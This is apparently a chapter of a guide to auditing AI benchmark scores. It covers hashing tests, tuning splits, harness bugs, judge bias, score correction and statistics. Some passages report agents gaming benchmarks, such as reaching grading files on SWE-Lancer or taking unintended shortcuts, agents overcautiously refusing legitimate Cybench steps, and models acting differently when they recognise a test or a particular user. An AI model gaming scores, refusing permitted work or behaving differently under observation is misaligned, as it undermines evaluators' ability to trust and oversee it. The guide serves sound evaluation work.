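The custodian can prove that nobody altered the test after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic *hash* of the files before the first run. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the questions. An auditor who later receives the files can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the originals. The custodian should hash the whole file, not each answer separately, because anyone could guess a short answer such as "yes" and check the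 guess against its hash. A matching hash does not show that the original answers were correct.

Where the model runs also matters. For data security, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through another company, Fireworks, after confirming on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well there. However, the service failed so often that Epoch had to use a random sample of 100 problems from the main set, which made the score less precise. This approach also works only for models that other companies can host, which rules out most leading commercial models.

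For those, the evaluator has to assume the developer will see every question sent. In the invented example, the agency could write 600 questions, publish a random 100 for anyone to criticise, and have an outside benefits adviser audit a random 100 of the other 500. It could then send the 500 through the live product mixed in with ordinary enquiries, so the company could not easily pick them out. The company would still have them in its records, so the agency should use them for only one decision, publish them with their answers so that anyone can check the whole key, and write new ones for the next test.

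## Was the test carried out as described?

The 92% score can be wrong even if the company's 500 questions resemble real enquiries and every reference answer is correct. Somebody may have tested an old version of the assistant, cut its responses short or counted a failed connection as a wrong answer. To find such faults, a checker compares the company's description of the test with its implementation, from the written plan to the logs.

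Two documents from 2026 give guidance on running tests that a program or an LLM judge scores automatically. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it in January as an initial public draft and took comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The July best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and links to the draft, so an auditor should cite AI 800-2 as a draft unless NIST has since published a final version. A separate draft from November, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and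 is open for comment until 22 February.

### The protocol and the items used for tuning

The *protocol* is the plan for the whole run, covering which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the responses. A typical fault is to decide some of this after seeing results, for instance by running the test several times and reporting the best run. The checker can compare the date of the protocol with the time of the earliest log, then list every run and identify which ones the protocol called for. The International Network considers it best practice to also *preregister* the test, which means that evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report of results before they start work with the model.

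Some changes during testing are legitimate. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the system shows the ability being measured, and it usually takes several attempts. An evaluator might reword an ambiguous instruction or change the format to one the model needs. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Evaluators can inflate a score by tuning the prompts on the same items that they report. Suppose the benefits company tries 20 wordings of the assistant's standing instructions on all 500 questions, and that all 20 are equally good. Repeat runs of the invented test vary with a standard deviation of about 3.2 questions. The best of 20 runs will, on average, score about six questions above the true level, a gain of 1.2 percentage points from luck alone. The gain is larger if some of the wordings happen to suit those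 questions.

The International Network counts this among the commonest and most damaging mistakes in elicitation. Its rule is that the items used for tuning must be entirely separate from those used for the reported result, and that evaluators should not look at the second group while they are still tuning. As a starting point, it suggests three sets:

- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the responses
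- a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with 20–30% of the items, for the final reported run only

With 500 questions, the company might use five to explore, 370 to tune and 125 to report. The reported score would be much less precise. At 92%, its standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for all 500 questions. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in the first two sets usually matters more than their share of the total. The company could reasonably tune on 95 questions and report on 400, which would lower the standard error to 1.4 points.

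To check that the tuning and evaluation sets were kept separate, the auditor needs the item numbers in each set and the logs of the tuning runs. A short program can then search those logs for items from the evaluation set. This works only if evaluators labelled each log with its purpose, as the network recommends, so that the auditor can tell debugging runs from final ones.

### Code, prompts and settings

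Evaluators often correct the harness partway through a series of tests. If they don't repeat the earlier runs, two models in the same table may have taken slightly different tests. Each log should contain a *commit hash*, a code that identifies one exact version of the software. The checker compares these hashes with the version named in the report, then installs that version on a clean machine and runs a few items. The version number can also show what kind of change was made. In the scheme the International Network suggests, the first part changes when the design of the test changes, the second when evaluators add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Even a bug fix can change scores, so the checker should ask whether anyone repeated the earlier runs after each fix.

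Of the 57 evaluation harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied, only five (8.8%) alert users when a score falls between runs, and only 13 (22.8%) report any uncertainty around a score.

A prompt template can look correct in the code but produce a prompt that omits the question or repeats the standing instructions. In tests of AI agents, the prompt may also combine conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the model's provider and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a case where the scaffold's prompts conflicted with the benchmark's instructions on when to decline to answer, and accuracy fell. The checker should read the complete logged text that the model received for at least one item of each kind.

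The International Network advises evaluators who compare models to always use the same scoring rules and graders, but to decide how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the comparison. If a prompt works badly with one model, the evaluator learns little about what that model could do with a better prompt. But if the evaluator wants to know how well each model handles a particular prompt, every model must get that prompt.

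It is easy to omit sampling settings such as temperature, or the *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The protocol may specify high effort while the harness leaves the field blank, so the provider's default applies. The checker compares the recorded requests with the protocol field by field and reports every blank. For the agency's claim, the reasoning effort must also match that of the live product.

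A missing tool or a small token budget can make a capable model fail. In evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools sometimes accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. The checker should count the runs that hit a limit before finishing, search the logs for error messages such as "command not found", and rerun the affected items with the tool working or the budget raised.

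### Providers and safeguards

A model may perform worse than it should because of how a company serves it. Some providers use *quantisation*, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely to save memory. Others allow shorter inputs or have bugs in the software that runs the model. These problems may not show up in the average score.

The International Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores. That set has only five items, which is too few for this check. A model that should score 92% would get all five right about 66% of the time, and one degraded to 80% would still do so about 33% of the time. A better check is to send 100 or more public questions through both the provider and the developer's own service, much as Epoch AI did before it tested DeepSeek's model through another company.

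Safeguards, which prevent a model from giving harmful help, can also lower a score, because an evaluator may mistake a refusal for an inability. Some refusals are easy to miss because the model stops making progress without giving an explicit refusal. An evaluator measuring a dangerous ability usually needs the safeguards turned off, but the agency's test should leave them as they are in the live product. In either case, the checker confirms the setting with the provider and counts refusals separately from wrong answers.

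### The test environment and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An AI agent works inside a test environment, such as a simulated airline database or a copy of a website. The International Network leaves most problems specific to agents to other guidance, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

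The checklist is based on two conditions. A test has *task validity* if an agent can complete a task when and only when it has the ability that the test targets. It has *outcome validity* if the scoring passes the agent when and only when it has completed the task. To protect task validity, evaluators should clear all leftover data between tasks, prevent the agent from accessing the answers, and freeze the environment when they release the test. They should also specify the versions of any tools and stop the run if an outside service fails.

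Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They then showed experimentally how much some of these faults could distort a score. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they repaired using the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured distortion |
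|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Doing nothing counts as success on tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% too high |
| τ-bench | The scoring also accepts a response that lists every possible answer | 40% too high |
| WebArena | The text matching is loose, and nobody had validated the LLM judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach the files that decide whether they pass | A score of 100% with no task solved |
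| KernelBench | The tests of generated code vary too few features of the input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The scoring counted some attacks that had not succeeded | 33 points too high |

The largest figures show how much an agent could gain from a fault, which may be far more than real agents did gain. The 38% for τ-bench is the score of a program that returns empty responses to the airline tasks, which beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, a capable agent that looks up the rules and correctly declines to change a non-refundable ticket passes legitimately. The OSWorld figure comes from one agent. These measurements all date from July 2025, and the benchmarks' maintainers may have corrected some of the faults since.

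Running the test on two dummy systems can reveal many such faults with little effort. The first always gives the reference answer, so it should pass every item. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar program, called an oracle solver, to show that every task is possible. The second dummy system does nothing useful. For the benefits test, it could answer all 500 questions with "please contact your local office". If 30 of those responses pass, the checker should read those items and the grader's explanations. A do-nothing program would have exposed the bug in Chen's harness, because the harness would have credited the program with the right database.

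Unusual patterns of success are another warning sign. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack, and the researchers found that the environment contained an easy way for agents to bypass the task. Removing it lowered success rates by 10%.

### Error handling

Remote services fail often enough that any long test needs a rule for handling errors. Zhao and colleagues found that these services accounted for 48.5% of the issues in preparing a model for testing. Causes included rejected credentials, changed addresses and request limits. Across all stages, missing checks on the harness's input caused 17.2% of issues. Without such checks, a harness may run on bad data and still produce a plausible score.

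Suppose that 20 of the 500 benefits questions get no response because the connection fails, and the assistant answers 460 of the other 480 correctly. The score is 92% if the harness counts the failures as wrong answers and 95.8% if it leaves them out. Neither rule is always right. If the evaluator's own network failed, the evaluator should repeat those questions, because the failure has nothing to do with the assistant. But a failure in the assistant's search tool might also affect the public.

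The checker should confirm that the number of planned items equals the number of graded responses plus the number of recorded errors. It also helps to cause errors on purpose, for example by disconnecting the network, returning an empty response and sending a damaged file, and to see what the harness records for each. This test would have revealed the fault in Gilda and Gilda's harness, which recorded every script failure as a success.

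### Reading the logs

Most of these checks rely on the logs. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs for both the system under test and any LLM judge, and to record the model version, provider, commit hash and settings. Without those details, a reader may be unable to interpret the logs.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other organisations set out a method for studying logs (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis and organises the logs in a database, then reads some of them by hand and turns the general question into specific signs to look for. Next, the analyst builds a *scanner*, a program or language model that searches for those signs, and validates it against human judgement before analysing the results.

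The researchers' worked example began with an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. When they read some of the logs, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Someone who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. The researchers searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but models refused in too many different ways for this to work. They therefore had a language model sort whole logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first this model sometimes carried on with the security task instead of classifying the log, so they rewrote its instructions.

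A checker with thousands of logs has to choose which to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a limit, items on which repeated attempts gave different results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Those short successes matter because models sometimes pass by an unintended shortcut, which can be seen in the log but not in the score. To estimate how often something happens, the checker also needs to read a random sample of logs.

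Before relying on a scanner, the checker has to look at logs the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 30 of the benefits assistant's 500 responses as refusals, and a person confirms 27 of them. The person then reads a random fifth of the other 470 and finds two more refusals. The scanner probably missed about ten in total, so the best estimate is 37 refusals among the 500 responses.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passing runs and in failed runs. If nearly all attempted shortcuts occur in runs that failed anyway, they have done little to inflate the score.

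They applied their method to the airline tasks in τ-bench, using the logs of 13 agents. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

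Those two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, so the doubling came almost entirely from removing tasks with scores near zero. Kirgis and colleagues had begun with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found faults that raise scores in the same set of tasks. The benchmark therefore scored weak agents too high and capable ones too low, and neither audit alone gives the correct score.

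The logs also showed that agents with similar scores can differ in ways that would matter to a company choosing one for real customers. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

One objection to using a language model to read logs is that it can make the same kinds of mistake as one that grades answers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished record is much easier than carrying out a long task. That seems right for obvious signs, such as an error message. For subtler questions, such as whether an agent meant to mislead, how far to trust the model depends on how well it agrees with human readers.

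### When a model recognises a test

A score is useful for predicting ordinary use only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. A model that detects signs of a test may become more cautious, put in more effort or give the response it associates with passing. This is mainly a problem of validation, because it can happen even when the harness runs exactly as specified, but the signs often come from the implementation. In AgentHarm, a safety benchmark, error messages revealed the path of a folder called "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

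Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. A checker can search the logs for remarks about being tested, but finding none is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. According to the online post *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot*, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested about 21% of the time, but identified the test log 79% of the time when shown one log from a test and one from real use. Guessing would give 50%. The post argues that even a slight suspicion could change what a model does. Figures from such comparisons need care, because *Measuring eval awareness* found that a common version of the measure is fragile and that the result can depend on which log comes first.

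Recognising a test can push a model's behaviour in different directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B. When the reasoning described the request as a test of the model's ability to follow instructions, the model was more likely to comply than when it described a test of the model's limits, by 24 to 46 percentage points across comparisons. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed amount to the score.

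A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues changed only the apparent user. They ran Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which gives the model the user's email address, and added a short file with the user's name and job. The 280 identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public.

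For each identity, the models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded responses and handled borderline requests. The user's identity did not directly affect the right answer in any of these tasks. The table compares results for the general public with those for well-known people in AI, and with those for one of them, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic.

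| Measure | Average for well-known people in AI | Amanda Askell |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted | 1.4 points lower | 5.0 points lower |
| Use of reasoning when predicting its behaviour | 4.0 points more often | 25 points more often |
| Suspicion of borderline requests | Varied by person | 7.3 points less often |

The models also estimated their chance of solving hard problems 1.5 points lower for the well-known group, and gave that group grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average effects are small, though Zhong and colleagues found them highly statistically significant. Some individual effects were much larger. For example, borderline requests that appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender met with suspicion 14 points more often than those from the general public.

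The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell on 22, significantly so on 16. But the researchers had chosen Askell because the effect was already large on Claude. When they repeated the full experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th of the 280 identities.

In 14,066 trials on the two Claude models, a judge model found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and being tested in 1.5%. The researchers saw no obvious harm in the scenarios they tried, and a model that recognises a person has not necessarily recognised a test. The results still matter to evaluators because the account name, email address and folder names are part of the test implementation, even when nobody lists them among the settings.

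For the invented assistant, the checker should use an ordinary account with no sign of an audit firm, and remove item numbers and phrases such as "test case" from the questions. To measure the effect of these signs, the checker can send the same 100 questions several times with them and several times without. If the average scores differ by more than repeat runs normally do, the score without the signs better indicates how the assistant will perform for the public.

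### When a repeat run gives 87%

Suppose the checker reruns the company's 500 questions and the assistant gets 435 right (87%), but the company reported 460 (92%). The gap could be due to chance, a bug, different settings, a change in the model, or several of these together.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test, because the checker only has to rerun the test unchanged. Two more runs give 437 and 434. One run has a standard deviation of 3.2 questions, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5. The gap of 25 questions is more than five times that, so chance alone can't plausibly explain it. The usual formula for comparing two percentages understates how unusual the gap is, at about 2.6 standard errors, because it assumes the runs used different random samples of questions, when they used the same 500.

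Next, the checker compares the runs question by question. The assistant now fails 35 questions that it passed before, and passes ten that it failed. In the earlier example, the assistant had an even chance of passing 40 of the questions, and it passed 20 of those in the company's run. On a repeat, about ten of those 20 would fail and about ten of the other 20 would pass. Chance accounts for roughly ten changes in each direction, which leaves 25 new failures to explain. The checker also asks how many times the company ran the test, since the best of 20 runs would score about six questions above the average. In this case there was only one run.

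The checker can find out whether the responses changed or only the grading by running the company's stored responses through the checker's own grader and the checker's new responses through the company's grader.

| | Company's grader | Checker's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Company's stored responses | 460 | 459 |
| Checker's new responses | 436 | 435 |

Using the checker's grader instead of the company's changes the score by one question, while using the checker's responses instead of the company's changes it by 24. If the company's stored responses had scored 435 with the checker's grader, the checker would have looked for a change in the judge model, rubric or answer key.

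The checker reads the logs of the 35 new failures to look for a bug. Six contain no response. The checker's harness had sent too many questions at once, the search tool had timed out, and the harness had counted the empty responses as wrong. When the checker sends those six questions again more slowly, the assistant gets all six right.

A difference in settings should be visible in the requests, so the checker compares the company's recorded requests with the new ones. Everything matches except the maximum response length, which the company had set at 800 tokens and the checker's harness at 400. Five of the new failures are responses that stop mid-sentence, before giving the deadline that the rubric requires. All five pass when rerun with the company's limit. The checker reran only the affected questions because a change of five or six questions would be hard to detect in the total score,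 which varies by about that much anyway.

The corrected score is 446, still 14 short of the company's 460. The company admits that its provider updated the model after the original test without changing the model's name. The company can still get the older version, so the checker runs both versions five times each through the corrected harness. The older one averages 460 and the current one 446. The standard error of that difference is about two questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Both versions search the same official guidance on the same day, which rules out a change in the guidance.

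| Cause | Questions lost |
|---|---|
| Bug: failed searches counted as wrong answers | 6 |
| Setting: lower limit on the length of a response | 5 |
| Model: update by the provider | 14 |
| Total | 25 |

If the older version were no longer available, the checker could ask the company to run its own unchanged harness again. A score near 460 would mean the cause was still in the checker's setup. A score near 446 would point to the model or the guidance it searches, which both sides now share. To tell those apart, the checker could give the current model the search results stored in the company's original logs. If the score returned to about 460, the guidance would be the cause.

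The company's 92% was therefore correct for the older version, and the checker's 87% came partly from the checker's own mistakes. The assistant that the agency can buy today scores about 89% on these 500 questions. The checker should also report that the company left the limit on response length out of its description of the test, since anyone else repeating the test could make the same mistake.

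## Do the scoring and statistics support the result?

When the checker in the last example regraded the company's stored responses with a second grader, the score fell by one question, from 460 to 459. If both graders are LLM judges, this is weak evidence that the score is right, because two models can mark the same wrong answers correct. The agency still needs to know how often the judge makes mistakes, whether they tend to raise or lower the score, and how much chance could have affected it.

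### Checking the grader against people

To validate a grader, the checker compares its verdicts with those of people who know the subject. Two benefits advisers work blind, marking a random sample of the assistant's responses against the rubric, and a third settles disagreements, as in an audit of the answer key. The checker then calculates the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it fails.

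Suppose that the judge in the invented example passes 99% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its specificity is 60%. If 88.1% of the assistant's responses are really right, the judge will pass

0.881 × 0.99 + 0.119 × 0.40 = 92%.

The company's score is almost four points too high because the judge passed about 24 of the 60 or so wrong answers. Yet the judge agrees with the advisers on 94% of responses (0.881 × 0.99 + 0.119 × 0.60). A company could publish that figure as proof that its grading is sound, even though a judge that passed everything would agree with the advisers 88% of the time, because most of the responses are right.

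Real judges have shown the same pattern. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback that other models had given on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy.

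Measures of agreement that are stricter than the raw percentage don't solve this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, on rating scales, judges with "almost perfect" agreement with people could still lead evaluators to find nonexistent differences between systems. For most measures, the rate of false findings fell to a normal level only when agreement exceeded 0.99 out of 1. Running the judge twice doesn't solve it either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still strongly favour responses because of their position in the order.

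### Recent experiments on judge bias

Newer judges do better when given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with a response and the reference answer. They varied the judge's prompt and reasoning effort to make 60 designs, which averaged 96.5% accuracy. The true accuracy may be lower, because the researchers decided the correct verdict for 553 of the 600 questions by a vote of the judges themselves, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

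The designs differed much more in the kind of error they made. Wrong responses that the judge had passed made up 81% of the errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was too lenient and every error by GPT-5.5 was too strict. Two evaluators could therefore use equally accurate judges and still get scores that err in opposite directions.

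Judges also tend to favour their own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used 12 models both to write responses and to judge them. On some tasks a program could check every requirement, so the study could measure how often a judge passed a requirement that the response had failed. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own responses as with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, at 97%, so a large ratio can come from few errors.

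On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, self-preference moved scores by up to ten points. Some judges graded their own responses more harshly than other models' responses, so an evaluator cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount. In another medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection. A better precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer.

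A judge's prompt should also leave out earlier verdicts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a database to check whether an agent had moved the data correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but still failed the agent because of a false note, attributed to an expert, that the run had gone wrong.

Evaluators often use a panel of judges, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Panels help less when the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that judges' errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models and above 0.94 in panels of Qwen3 models. By the usual formula for averages, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent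 judges.

The voting rule also affects the scores. In the study of programming feedback, a simple majority of the 14 judges misjudged the quality of one model's feedback by 4.8 points, even after the researchers had repaired missing verdicts. When four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the largest error fell to 2.8 points. Jain and colleagues needed human marks to find that four was the right number, so using a panel still requires some human marking.

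### Correcting the score

If the checker knows how often a judge errs in each direction, a formula can estimate the true score:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed score is the share of responses that the judge passed. For the invented assistant, the formula gives (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.59, or 88.1%. Statisticians devised the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They take sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a group of responses that both people and the judge have marked.

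The correction is least reliable when the judge passes wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero. For a judge that passed 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the denominator would be 0.09, so a one-point change in the observed score would move the corrected score by about 11 points. If the denominator is zero, the judge's verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

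A calibration set can also contain too few wrong answers to estimate the judge's specificity precisely. Suppose the advisers mark a random 200 responses and find 24 wrong, of which the judge failed 14. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 39% to 76%, so the corrected score could range from roughly 82% to 91%. The checker can ask the advisers to mark extra wrong answers, but must find them independently of the judge's verdicts, because a set made up only of responses that the judge failed would make its specificity look perfect.

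The correction can also be badly wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points better. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's responses than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected the verdicts using one calibration set for both models, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, a gap larger than the margin of error.

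Fiedler got the direction right with a method called PPI++, which uses human marks on each model's own responses:

estimate = average human mark + λ × (judge's average on the whole test − judge's average on the human-marked responses)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a poor judge the estimate relies mainly on the human marks. Even this method overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity and specificity for each model they compare, and to weaken their claims if these are low or differ much between models.

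Lee and colleagues argue for sharing a calibration set because their formula still works when the test contains a different share of right answers from the calibration set, whereas several alternatives become biased. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and an evaluator cannot know whether they have without marking some of the new model's responses. The benefits company should therefore not reuse last year's calibration set for a new version of its assistant, which may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

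For a single score on a single test, the auditor can use human effort more efficiently by having the advisers mark all 40 responses that the judge failed and a random 160 of the 460 that it passed. If they find five right answers among the failures and eight wrong ones among the 160 passes, the estimated number of right answers is 460 × 152/160 + 5 = 442, or 88.4%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. The auditor doesn't need to assume anything about how the judge would behave on other responses, because the sample comes from the test itself.

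All these methods treat the human marks as the truth. If the advisers often disagree, the auditor should report how often, because the correction cannot be more accurate than their marks. It also cannot fix a wrong reference answer if the advisers mark from that answer.

### These questions, or questions like them

A score also varies by chance, from run to run and from one set of questions to another. The margin of error depends on which of these the evaluator counts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) names two quantities an evaluator might be estimating. They are *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the test.

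In the earlier invented example, the assistant always gets 440 of the 500 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. If we ignore errors by the judge, the 95% margins around 92% would be as follows.

| Target | One run | Five runs | A very large number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points | 0 |
| Generalised accuracy | ±2.4 points | ±2.1 points | ±2.0 points |

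Running the test more times can make the score on these 500 questions as precise as the company wants, but it hardly improves the estimate of generalised accuracy, which the agency needs. If a company ran the test 100 times and reported "92%, plus or minus 0.1", that margin would be correct for the score on these 500 questions but not for generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, the method gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the difference between them to predict the chance of a right answer:

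log(chance of right answer / chance of wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

It treats the difficulties of the test questions as a sample from a wider population of questions, which makes it possible to estimate performance on questions outside the test.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the scores were similar to those from simple averages, but the margins of error for generalised accuracy were narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who looked only at benchmark accuracy might pay more for a model that does no better on new questions.

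The method can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one that involved reading simple tables and one that involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

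The narrower margins of error depend on the statistical model being right, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. The method also needs plenty of data, because one run of one assistant can't show whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or from bad luck. For the 92% score, the auditor would do better to use a simple average with the right margin of error.

When two systems have answered the same questions, the auditor should compare them question by question. Suppose a rival assistant gets 475 of the 500 questions right, or 95%. The two margins overlap, since the first assistant's score could be as high as 94.4% and the rival's as low as 93.1%. But if the rival got 20 questions right that the first assistant missed, and missed only five that the first got right, its lead is three points with a margin of 1.9. That lead is unlikely to be luck.

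### Fifty templates of ten questions

The figure of ±2.4 points is also valid only if the 500 questions are independent. Suppose the company wrote 50 templates and made ten questions from each by changing the figures. One template might be "I have just lost my job and I have *X* in savings. Can I get help with my rent?" If the assistant misunderstands the savings rule, it will probably get several of the ten wrong, so the tenth question provides less new evidence than the first.

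The *within-template correlation* measures how much the results in a template go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all ten always pass or fail as a group. With *m* questions in each template and a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √3.7, or about 1.92. The margin grows from 2.4 to 4.6 points, the same as for 135 independent questions. A score of 92% then has a range of about 87% to 97%.

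Writing more questions from the same templates would barely help. If the company doubled the test by writing 20 questions from each template, the margin would fall only to 4.4 points. If it used 100 templates with ten questions each, the margin would fall to 3.2 points.

The auditor can work out the margin without knowing the correlation in advance, by calculating the average score for each template and measuring the spread of those 50 averages. The auditor does need to know which questions share a template, and a company may not think to record this. Questions about the same document or claimant need the same treatment.

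### Average, best and worst results

Two systems with the same average can behave very differently. In the table, the first assistant always fails the same 40 questions, the second is the one in the running example, and the third has an 8% chance of failing each question. *Pass@5* is the share of questions a system gets right at least once in five attempts, and *pass^5* is the share it gets right all five times.

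| Invented assistant | Mean accuracy | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 40 questions | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Has an even chance on 40 questions and always fails 20 | 92% | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| Fails any question 8% of the time | 92% | Almost 100% | 65.9% |

Mean accuracy is the chance that someone who asks once gets a right answer. Pass@*k* is useful if someone can recognise the best of several attempts, or if a single success would be dangerous. Claimants use the assistant because they don't know the right answer, so they couldn't reliably pick it out of five. Pass^*k* matters when people in the same position should get the same advice. The agency could deal with the first assistant by sending its 40 weak questions to staff, but could not do this with the third because its failures are unpredictable.

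None of these measures shows how bad the worst answer is. Leaving out a telephone number counts as one failure, and so does telling someone to cancel a benefit. To examine the *worst case*, the auditor would grade failures by severity and read the most serious ones. The auditor could also reword each question in several ways and record the lowest score. The worst result found depends on how many attempts the evaluator made, so the report should give that number.

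Researchers at Princeton University have tried to measure these properties systematically. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define 12 measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
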